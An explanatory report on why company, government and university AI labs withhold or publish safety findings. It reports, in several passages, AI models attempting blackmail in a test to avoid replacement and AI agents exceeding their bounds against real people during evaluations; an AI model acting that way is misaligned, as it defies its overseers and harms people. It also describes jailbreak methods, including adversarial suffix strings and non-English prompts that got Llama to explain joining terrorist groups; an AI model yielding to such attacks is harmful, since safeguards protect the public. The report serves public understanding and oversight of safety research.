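# How company, government and university labs differ in the AI safety findings they publish

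## Which labs are compared, and when is a safety finding hidden?

AI safety research studies whether AI systems can cause harm and whether safeguards work. A safety finding is any result or event that bears on either question. Most of the research comes from companies that build AI models, government bodies that test them, and university groups funded largely by public grants. All three publish findings, in papers, blog posts and system cards (the safety documents that companies release with new models), but they also leave some of what they learn unpublished. Their reasons depend a good deal on who funds the work and who can block publication.

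### Who pays, and who has access

A company lab is a research group inside a firm that develops AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Investors and customers pay for the research, and the researchers work for the business whose product they study, which gives them nearly complete access to it. They can examine a model's internals, test it months before the public hears of it and, within the company's privacy rules, see what users ask it to do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the major US academic institutions in the comparison.

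A government lab is a state body whose own staff test or study AI. The best funded is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). AISI says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is part of the Cabinet Office, and its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks, which is not quite the same as informing the public. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

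Both bodies depend on companies handing over models voluntarily. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying system can do, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The announcement doesn't mention access to users' conversations.

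A university lab is an academic group that gets most of its money from public grants, and whose members choose their topics and publish under their own names. Examples include Florian Tramèr's security group at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university, and several groups at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The university employs the professor, and doctoral students do much of the work. University labs have the least access to AI systems and data of the three kinds of lab. They mostly study open-weight models, which anyone can download, or use the same paid interface as any other customer. They normally can't get user logs or unreleased systems, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* recommends giving outside researchers more access to deployment data (records of how models behave in actual use).

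Plenty of work doesn't fit neatly into any of these sectors. Third-party evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that has also reviewed an incident at OpenAI, test models by agreement with the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that the companies pick their own assessors. University papers often have company employees among their authors, and AISI funds outside teams through more than £15 million in grants. The useful question here is who can stop publication. A paper with one OpenAI employee among its authors generally needs OpenAI's approval, whoever funded the rest of the work. The government can keep a grant-funded professor's findings secret only if the contract gives it a say over their release.

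### Four kinds of finding

The term "negative result" has two meanings. In the scientific sense, a safety method failed or an expected effect did not appear. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported that sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts, did worse than a much simpler classifier at spotting harmful requests. In the commercial sense, a negative result is bad news about a product, such as Anthropic's 2025 report that, in a staged scenario, its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Failed methods tend to go unpublished because they interest few people, and embarrassing product results because they would attract too much attention.

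An incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, unintended harm outside its permitted scope. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes one example, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) crossed boundaries during cybersecurity evaluations.

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon, used open models to automatically generate near-gibberish strings. The same strings also got commercial chatbots to give forbidden answers when pasted after a harmful request.

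A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with or carry out serious harm, for example in cybersecurity or biology. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports one. The testers had OpenAI models attack Zero Energy, a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so these results are little evidence of what an ordinary user could get the models to do.

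These categories overlap, so anyone who counts findings by type will count some of them twice. A jailbreak is also a negative result about a safeguard, and the incidents eWeek describes happened during capability evaluations.

### Five ways of staying out of sight

Knowledge stays hidden most thoroughly when nobody does the study. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI, so AISI's testers missed whatever they would have learned from it before release. Anthropic's reason for declining is harder to establish. According to Stan, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic that same month to hold new models back from the British testers until US officials had checked them. In October the UK government said that its early access would continue, but the responsible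 minister would not guarantee how long any such arrangement would last.

Cost also prevents studies. One evaluator told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that responsible testing with unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about them on the exploit market, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments and paying $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Low-budget tests that do go ahead can give reassuring results because they stop early. AISI warned in July 2026 that developers and policymakers who rely on such tests risk underestimating what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

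Researchers also get some results that they never write up. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the file drawer problem in 1979. It can happen without bad intent, for example because the effect was small, the student graduated, or the team had to move on to the next model.

Publishing a safety finding late is a milder form of hiding it, but how mild depends on when the danger begins. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises labs that develop models in secret and announce them only on release, because the public then bears a risk it does not know about. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the third-party evaluator Apollo Research, told Axios, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." If he is right, a safety report published on launch day is late, since the company may have been using the model internally for months.

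Authors can also publish only part of a finding, by cutting a passage or including an awkward number only in an average. For example, a company could report that its safeguards stop 98% of harmful requests across ten categories even if they were nearly perfect in nine and noticeably weaker in the tenth. A less obvious omission, related to AISI's warning about budgets, is the computing budget used in a hacking test. The test's success rate means little without it.

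Lastly, the finding may go only to a restricted audience, such as a regulator, another lab or the affected company. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and NIST notes that evaluators from across government may take part. Officials can therefore learn of findings that are not made public.

How easily an outsider can detect a hidden finding depends on how it was hidden. Restricted disclosure often leaves a trace, because somebody announces that the testing took place or a regular series of reports stops. ABC News reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. Delay usually becomes visible afterwards, when a paper turns out to be about a model the company finished long before. Cuts are visible if the authors mark them. An expert reader may notice a missing budget or baseline, but an unmarked cut in an otherwise complete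 text is almost impossible to detect.

People notice that a study wasn't done only if they expected someone to do it. Anthropic's refusal made the news because AISI routinely tests such models. There is almost no evidence of unpublished results unless someone leaks them, a former employee talks about them, or the researchers listed their experiments in a register before running them.

### Hidden share, hidden stock and the missing denominator

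Labs can be compared by the number of safety findings they hide or by the share they hide, and the two measures can rank labs differently. If *N* findings exist and *P* are published, the hidden stock is *N* − *P* and the hidden share is (*N* − *P*)/*N*. In an invented example, a company publishes 60 of its 100 findings and a university group publishes 3 of its 10. The company has the larger hidden stock (40 findings versus 7), but the university group has the larger hidden share (70% versus 40%).

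Which number matters depends on the reader's purpose. The stock of hidden findings matters more to someone who wants the missing knowledge, say to build a better safeguard, and that person would learn more from the company's files than from the university's. The share matters more to someone deciding how far to trust the published record, because three papers published out of ten could easily be the three that happened to work. Neither measure accounts for how important each finding is, and one unpublished result about biological weapons could matter more than the other 46 hidden findings combined.

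The measures also miss studies that nobody did, because these add nothing to *N*. A lab that avoids looking for safety problems can therefore have a hidden share of zero.

A worse problem in real cases is that outsiders can count *P* but usually cannot count the denominator, *N*. Without *N*, the example is reduced to 60 publications against 3. The company's publication list would be the same length whether it had 60 findings and hid none or had 600 and hid 90% of them, yet a naive comparison would call it the open one. Leaks help only a little because they establish only a minimum. If a former employee reveals five unpublished findings, *N* is at least 65 and the hidden share at least 8%, but both could be higher. *P* is also imprecise, since one system card may contain dozens of findings while a doctoral student may spread a single finding over two papers.

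Government testing is a rare partial exception. NIST announced that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. This figure covers completed evaluations, whether or not they were published, but it isn't a count of findings, since one evaluation might yield a single result or twenty. Calculating the share of evaluations that stayed hidden would require matching each one to a public report. CAISI's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which CAISI could test without any American company's cooperation.

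### When withholding protects the public

Labs sometimes have good reason to hide a safety finding. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues review the literature and make recommendations for AI labs in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. They treat publication as a hard choice because AI findings can contribute to catastrophic risk. ABC News contrasts AI with car safety, where US government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. The comparison is fair for many AI findings, such as how often a model ignores its instructions. It is less fair for findings such as a working jailbreak, which helps the people the safeguard was meant to stop, whereas crash data does not help anyone cause a crash. The usual compromise for jailbreaks is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed time for repair.

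Roughly, withholding a finding is justified when publishing it would help people do harm that outweighs the benefit to defenders and the public. It is self-serving when the harm it avoids falls mainly on the institution, such as lost sales, a minister's displeasure, or a rival group publishing the next paper first. Much other work goes unpublished only because nobody found the time. Both motives for withholding often apply to the same finding. An unrepaired jailbreak, for example, is both dangerous and embarrassing, so a company that keeps quiet about it can truthfully cite the danger, whatever its real reason.

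What a lab does is better evidence of why it withheld a finding than the motive it states. A lab that wants to protect the public can usually announce that a problem exists without publishing the details needed to cause harm, set a date for fuller publication, and tell someone who can fix the problem. If it does none of these, its appeal to public safety looks unconvincing. But outsiders can apply these tests only to findings they have heard about, and the worst cases of self-serving secrecy are presumably among those they haven't.

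## How do companies decide what to publish?

AI companies normally own their researchers' work and require pre-publication review, so a researcher who finds something worrying needs other people in the company to approve its release. Most of these reviewers would get more blame for a paper that went badly than credit for one that went well.

### From researcher to leadership

Companies describe their procedures only in outline, and the details vary. Typically, a researcher's finding goes to a team lead, then to legal and communications staff, and then to senior leaders if it is sensitive.

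The researcher usually has the most to gain from publishing. Scientists use published papers to show future employers what they can do, and many also want outsiders to check their work or act on it. But writing a paper takes weeks, because outside readers need a full account of the set-up and comparisons with earlier methods, while colleagues may need only a short memo and a chart. Many researchers also own stock in their employer, so publishing a finding that hurts the company can cost them money.

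The team lead decides whether a researcher gets the weeks needed to write a paper. A good paper helps the lead hire people, but writing it takes time away from the next model, which has a launch date. In 2024, OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of its GPT-4o model before launch, according to unnamed sources cited by Fortune (2024). A team working at that pace won't have much time to write up its findings.

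A company's lawyers gain almost nothing from a well-received paper, and they have to think about how a hostile reader might use it. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* mentions a lawsuit in which parents in North Carolina allege that AI features on a school-issued laptop encouraged a seventh grader to kill herself. If a company had published research showing that its chatbot sometimes did this, the plaintiffs could cite the paper as proof that the company knew. Keeping the research internal gives only partial protection, because a court can order the company to hand it over. A company that cared only about liability might prefer not to do the study.

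Communications staff worry that publishing a safety finding will bring bad headlines. In 2025, Anthropic received much hostile coverage after reporting that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test. Anthropic then ran similar tests on other developers' models and found that many of them also attempted blackmail. The developers of those models had avoided the earlier bad press by not publishing such a result.

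When deciding what to publish, senior leaders have to weigh a finding's commercial value and the likely reaction of rivals and regulators. A safety method can be valuable because a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and helped turn chatbots into products. Leaders may also sincerely worry about misuse.

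Companies also have good reasons to publish. A reputation for safety helps a company recruit and win cautious customers, and a company that publishes its tests early can influence which tests governments later require. But bad press can come the day after publication, while these benefits are spread over years.

Several reviewers can together block many papers even if each one approves most of them. If four reviewers each approve 90% of papers and decide independently, all four will approve only about 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Researchers presumably also learn which topics reviewers object to and stop proposing them, so review can discourage work on those topics without rejecting any papers.

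### Google DeepMind's embargo

The most detailed account of review inside an AI company comes from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper relied on seven unnamed current and former DeepMind scientists. They said that researchers now needed several approvals and that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months.

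DeepMind refused to release some papers, according to ITdaily's summary of the story, *Gemini Above All*. These included papers with sensitive details about Gemini, Google's family of models, or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. One unnamed scientist called a ban on publishing a "career killer". The company also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. In one reported case, DeepMind blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might seem hostile. An unnamed person close to DeepMind disputed this, telling the Financial Times that the company does not block papers about security flaws and routinely publishes them through coordinated disclosure.

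DeepMind officially replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). ITdaily reports that the company acknowledged a change of policy, so it is fairly safe to say that the rules became stricter. The claims about particular blocked papers come from anonymous scientists, and an anonymous person contradicts one of them.

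For safety findings, the reported reluctance to publish results that make Gemini look bad matters more than the embargo, which only delays publication. A paper showing that Gemini refuses fewer dangerous requests than a rival might never come out, and customers would choose between the two models without knowing this. DeepMind's review didn't stop all disappointing results. In March 2025, days before the Financial Times story, DeepMind published some on sparse autoencoders, but these reflected badly on a research method and gave customers no reason to leave Gemini.

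DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have made it harder to recruit. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people worldwide for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter rules.

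Researchers may also have had other reasons to leave Google. Current and former staff told Nolan about better-paid offers, the chance to get stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. OpenAI has had well-publicised disputes over publication too, yet it hired 5.7 people for each departure in 2025, which weakens the case that secrecy drives researchers away. Researchers who dislike one company's rules may also struggle to find a more open employer with as much computing power. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* observed in January 2026 that companies were withholding research they might once have shared.

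### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's harm to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had quit amid frustration, according to the four unnamed sources described in Futurism's *Closed Book*. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that he wrote in an internal farewell message of a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED also got that wording from its sources.

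The company's defence is better documented, because WIRED saw the message about the concerns that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff after Cunningham left. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution. Because it was putting AI into the world, he wrote, it should build solutions as well as point out problems. OpenAI also told WIRED that the team does rigorous work, including on where AI may cause disruption. The team had published some work. Cunningham co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page at METR, the evaluator where he now works.

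The New York Times took up the subject in April 2026, in a piece by Jasmine Sun. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a commentary on her article, lists five subjects on which Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy and lobbying work, had reportedly killed or sidelined research:

- the environmental impact of AI
- the gender gap in ChatGPT use
- the divide between urban and rural users
- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
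- long-run economic forecasts

Several people made this claim anonymously, but Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Saunders points out that Lehane did not deny that OpenAI was giving some kinds of research a lower priority. Sun's unnamed sources went further, saying the company would not publish a problem until it had a solution.

Such a rule, or at least a habit, probably exists. Kwon's message states a milder version of it. A former OpenAI policy researcher, also anonymous, described the same difficulty in mid-2025, before either newspaper story. But the accounts may not be fully independent, since the same few people could be the sources for more than one of them.

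The rule makes sense for a working jailbreak, but much less for economic research, because nobody can do harm with a statistic about how many women use ChatGPT. If a company applied it strictly to AI safety, it would stay silent longest about the problems nobody knows how to solve. Lehane may have had scientific grounds in some cases, and Saunders concedes that people can reasonably object to long-run forecasts about such a new technology.

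OpenAI may treat economic studies differently from tests of whether a model is dangerous. There is less evidence about its safety teams. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that much of its safety work goes unpublished. However, an anonymous former employee recalled that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in 2024, had mostly been free to publish.

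Miles Brundage, who led an OpenAI team preparing for advanced AI, is one of the few people to discuss the review process under their own name. When he left in October 2024, he said that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but that the constraints had become too much for him. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that he went independent mainly to have more freedom and time for issues that affect the whole industry. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved the team's economic researchers elsewhere in the company.

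OpenAI had written internal rules on publishing by 2024, but its best-known public commitment is older and very general. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Studies of AI's effect on jobs seem to be among the research it promised to share.

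### Anthropic's case-by-case judgement

In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic said that it generally does not publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. Its approach to publishing safety research is less formal. In late 2023, a prominent staff member, speaking anonymously, described a policy of publishing such research even when it hurt the company commercially, though not all of it was published. Another senior researcher said in 2025 that staff were mostly free to publish, and that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it.

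Both were describing their own employer, and neither said how much stays internal. Still, Anthropic does publish findings that probably don't help its sales. In January 2026 it released research on people who had let its model Claude make personal decisions for them and later regretted it. It has also published experiments in which junior engineers using its coding tool didn't finish their tasks much faster and understood the work less. Saunders contrasts these papers with the studies that OpenAI reportedly dropped.

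He adds that Anthropic has built part of its brand on publishing bad results. This doesn't make the results less true, but a company that gains from looking candid has a commercial reason to publish moderately bad news. That reason gets weaker as the news gets worse, so the company might be less open about a finding that could stop a launch. Anthropic doesn't publish everything, and the results of an internal employee survey became public in April 2026 only because someone leaked them.

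Anthropic has since seen how a safety finding can disrupt its business. In June 2026, days after it released new models, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by turning the models off for everyone. Sherwood News reports that officials had told the company about a possible jailbreak. The Wall Street Journal traced the order to discussions between officials and the head of Amazon, whose researchers had got round some of the safeguards. Anthropic played down the technique and said it could also affect other companies' models. Although Anthropic announced the order in a blog post, the episode gives AI companies a stronger reason to be careful about whom they tell when they find a jailbreak.

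### Is it hoarding, or just lack of time?

"Safety hoarding" is the hypothesis that AI companies hold back important safety research for commercial reasons, such as avoiding bad publicity or keeping a lead over rivals. The researcher who proposed it in 2025 was confident that the companies keep some safety work internal, but much less confident about why. The researcher thought most of the unpublished work probably stays internal because writing up results takes time and many of them are only small improvements.

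Companies may leave findings unpublished because researchers lack time to write them up or because the companies deliberately withhold them. If lack of time is the main cause, most of the unpublished work should be dull, and bad news about products should go unpublished about as often as good news of similar interest. If companies are withholding findings, the unpublished work should tend to be embarrassing or commercially valuable. The reported cases at DeepMind and OpenAI fit the second pattern, but reporters look for suppressed scandals and are unlikely to hear about minor experiments that were never written up. The cases are therefore decent evidence that companies sometimes withhold research for commercial reasons, but almost no evidence of how often they do so.

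Lack of time could easily explain most unpublished work even if deliberate suppression causes most of the harm. Suppose a company has 100 unpublished findings, of which 90 are minor and the other ten were deliberately suppressed. Lack of time would explain 90% of the gap, but a regulator would want to see the ten suppressed findings.

Lack of time can also bias what companies publish, because somebody decides how researchers spend their time. A team lead with two interesting results and one free month may well choose the one that makes the product look good, without thinking of this as suppression. The other result stays on a list of things to write up, without anyone rejecting it, and a year later the model is obsolete.

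If effort is the main obstacle to publishing, a company that lets its researchers post short, unpolished notes should release much of its backlog, including the unflattering findings. Anthropic already has a blog for alignment research that is less polished than a paper, and DeepMind's team released its sparse autoencoder results as an informal post. If a company publishes many quick notes about methods but none about its own product's failures, the effort of writing probably isn't the reason.

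In a 2025 study of why self-driving car companies rarely share crash data, Sandhaus and colleagues found that some regard their safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. AI companies have a similar motive not to publish safety findings, but they can share them privately with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. This could help companies fix a shared weakness quickly, but university researchers don't receive the information and may spend months rediscovering what several companies already know.

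### Resignations as an unofficial channel

An employee can quit and talk about something a company won't publish. The Center for AI Safety reported in its September 2026 newsletter that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that month and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

Within weeks, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years there and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay on October 3, he argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He called the company's culture "broken" in an NPR interview (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of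 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Coxon and Robinson spoke under their own names, unlike nearly all the sources for the disputes at DeepMind and OpenAI, and they gave up their jobs to do it. Writing about an earlier group of departures from OpenAI, in 2024, Lawfare argued that people at a leading company who believe AI is extremely dangerous have perhaps their best chance of reducing the danger by staying. If they leave anyway, they have probably concluded that the company will not support the work. The same argument applies to Coxon and Robinson.

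This inference is reasonable but weak in any single case, since people also leave because they are tired or have a better offer. Some resign over other matters. Tech Brew (2026) reports that in February 2026 the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig announced her departure in a newspaper essay about advertising in ChatGPT. Around the same time, a researcher named Sharma left Anthropic and planned to study poetry, writing of constant pressure to set aside what matters most.

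Resignations mostly reveal the judgements of departing staff. Robinson's readers learned that someone with inside knowledge of OpenAI's safety reports thought the company careless. That is worth knowing, but it would not help an outside researcher reproduce a failed test or repair a safeguard. Departing staff generally remain bound by confidentiality, so they tend not to disclose the details. They also lose access to new findings when they leave, so their knowledge soon goes out of date.

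Companies can also restrict what staff say publicly after they leave. From at least 2019, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, exposed the practice in 2024 by telling a reporter about it, according to Obsolete. Google DeepMind faced a similar dispute in November 2026, when the Washington Post reported that many of its staff had signed a non-disparagement clause that continues to apply after they leave. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Google told the Post that it does not plan to enforce the clause against former staff. The A.V. Club reports that Google has begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones.

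Whistleblower law may void parts of such clauses, but an employee would need a lawyer to find out which. An anonymous DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people."

Staff who pass on information while still employed risk their jobs. OpenAI parted ways with three researchers around the start of October 2026, and said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company may have had good grounds, since it has secrets to protect, including some that would be dangerous if misused. But a colleague who was considering telling a journalist about an unpublished safety finding would probably still take the departures as a warning.

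## How do government bodies decide what to publish?

Government labs have no product to sell, so a bad test result doesn't lose them a sale or delay a launch. But their researchers work for politicians, who have their own reasons to dislike some findings. The researchers also rely on companies for access to the models they most need to test.

### Ministers first, the public second

The British government founded AISI in 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) says the institute would share its findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public. The public's place at the end of that list might be an accident, but it fits the rest of the paper. The department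 wanted the institute to give government current information so that ministers could write better rules. It also argued that only governments can run tests on national security questions, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. If testers build a biological weapons test from classified material, they may have to classify the results too.

The department also promised "publicly accountable evaluations" and complained that nobody outside the AI companies could verify the companies' own tests. But an institute can be accountable without publishing everything, because a minister can answer to Parliament for its work while keeping most of its results private.

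An AISI researcher who finds a dangerous capability has done the main part of the job once ministers, the security agencies and the developer know about it. Publishing the finding takes more work, and the Civil Service Code forbids British officials from disclosing official information without authority.

### What officials hold back

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024), the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its evaluation results, with restrictions on "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". That could mean 10% of the results or 90%, so nobody could hold AISI to this promise.

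The security restriction is easy to defend when a report would teach people how to do harm, but less so for a headline result, because AISI can announce that a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work without publishing the instructions.

The restriction on proprietary information protects companies that share models before release. A test report could reveal a launch date or a new ability that rivals would like to know about. Most such secrets lose their value once the model is on sale, so they are a better reason for delaying a report by weeks or months than for never publishing it.

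AISI also keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. If a test's questions become public, they can end up in the text that companies use to train models, and a model may then score well because it has memorised the answers. A company could also train its model to behave well on that test. NIST takes a similar precaution with an evaluation platform it announced in July 2026, which grades models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). These risks are a good reason to hide the questions but not the scores, though a score is hard to interpret if readers can't see how difficult the test was.

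AISI's policy doesn't list political embarrassment as a factor in deciding what to publish, and any government would be unlikely to list it. But the government that pays for AISI also wants people to use AI. In 2023 the department hoped that the institute's work would "pave the way for increased adoption of advanced AI in this country", and a series of alarming reports could discourage that adoption.

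Officials sometimes compromise by publishing a result without naming the product. In its 2024 paper, AISI reported that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, and that basic prompting was enough to break a model's safeguards. It didn't name the models in either case, so readers couldn't tell which products to avoid.

Government labs also have strong reasons to publish. Scientists want credit for their work, and a lab that pays less than OpenAI needs to offer them something else. Politicians want to see results for the money. AISI also has a reputation that would be hard to keep without publishing anything. Kahn (2026) reports in *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute* that British policy specialists point to the institute with pride as proof that their government can be innovative.

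### Does voluntary access soften the findings?

British law doesn't require AI companies to let AISI test their models before release. If AISI publishes a finding that embarrasses a company on launch day, the company can refuse AISI access to its next model, and AISI would then know less about the systems it exists to study. A careful official might therefore soften a sentence or let the company announce the result first, even if the company has made no threat.

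Companies, too, would lose something by refusing government testing. Testing by a respected government body reassures customers, and AISI can draw on security expertise that companies lack. Refusing also attracts attention, as Anthropic found in September 2026.

A parliamentary answer is the clearest evidence that companies' interests affect what the British government discloses. On 2 January 2026 a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to its Gemini 3 model, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer dated 14 January, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". He cited "commercial and security sensitivities" and added that AISI aims to publish results where possible.

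The question was only about who had given AISI access to models that were already public. A yes or no seems unlikely to have helped an attacker, so the commercial reason was probably more important. The refusal means that when AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it tested the model and withheld the results or never had access.

Companies also partly control how the public hears about AISI's results. Kahn notes that they frequently publish AISI's findings in the technical reports they release with their models. A company can quote the reassuring findings at length and shorten the others, and readers would notice only if AISI published its own version.

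Kahn called for far greater scrutiny of AISI in August 2026, after AI agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. The episode is better evidence of how carefully AISI runs its tests than of how openly it reports them. AISI itself disclosed the episode in its *Incident Report* (2026), which Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called "refreshingly accessible and candid". The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so AISI was publishing awkward news about two companies whose cooperation it needs.

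AISI's report on OpenAI's models and the Zero Energy network is also evidence, though weaker, that AISI doesn't hide bad news about its partners. A company may not mind a government announcing that its model is extremely good at hacking, since customers also learn from this that the model is powerful. A report that a company's safeguards had failed would be a better test of AISI's independence.

In September, Anthropic refused to submit its model, the same month the White House reportedly asked for models to be held back from the British. AISI might fear this kind of refusal as retaliation, but there is no sign that Anthropic was reacting to anything AISI had published.

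Testers who want to keep a company's goodwill could also run easier tests, which would leave nothing to cut from the report. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, a response to AISI's change of name, warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear systems before they were ready. AISI has since run harder tests, which is some evidence against this happening.

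There is decent evidence that voluntary access makes the British government secretive about which models it has tested, but little evidence that it has made AISI tone down its results, though successful toning down would be hard to spot. Kahn reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, where Narayan oversees it. He also reports that its new director, Henry de Zoete, helped conceive the institute while working for an earlier prime minister. Kahn expects de Zoete to have more influence than his predecessors, partly because of the move. Being closer to the centre of government could help AISI get its findings heard, but it also gives senior politicians more reason to care what the institute publishes.

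### The report NIST never released

The best-documented case of a government lab withholding a safety finding comes from the US. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems to find their weaknesses (red-teaming) at a conference on machine learning for information security in Arlington, Virginia. NIST organised the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety group, as part of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme.

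The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an investigation by WIRED, lists four targets:

- Llama, Meta's open-weight language model
- Anote, a platform for building AI models
- a tool for generating video avatars from the company Synthesia
- a security system from Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco

The teams used NIST's own AI 600-1 risk framework to judge how well the systems resisted misuse such as spreading disinformation or leaking private data. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards. Llama, for example, would explain how to join terrorist groups if the user asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave advice on cyberattacks. The exercise also reportedly showed that some of the framework's categories were too vague to be useful.

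NIST never released the finished report of the participants' findings. One participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short note on a Williams College website. The participant pointed out that it was January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office, and told readers to "draw your own conclusions", but didn't claim to know why the report wasn't released.

Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. One anonymous participant suspected political resistance to anything connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory is that the government had lost interest in this kind of risk and wanted to focus on AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST staff member said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared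 the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

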